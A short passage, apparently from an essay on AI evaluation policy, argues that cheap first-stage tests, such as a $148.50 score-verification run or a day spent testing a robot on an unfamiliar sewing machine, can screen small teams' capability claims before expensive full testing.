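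Giving every small team the full set of tests would be wasteful, since most of the claims are false. A short first test costs much less. The run that checked the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score cost $148.50, and a stranger could learn a good deal about Integral AI's robot in a day by testing it with an unfamiliar sewing machine. Only a team that passed would need the expensive tests, and a low prior would no longer be a reason to refuse to consider its claim.
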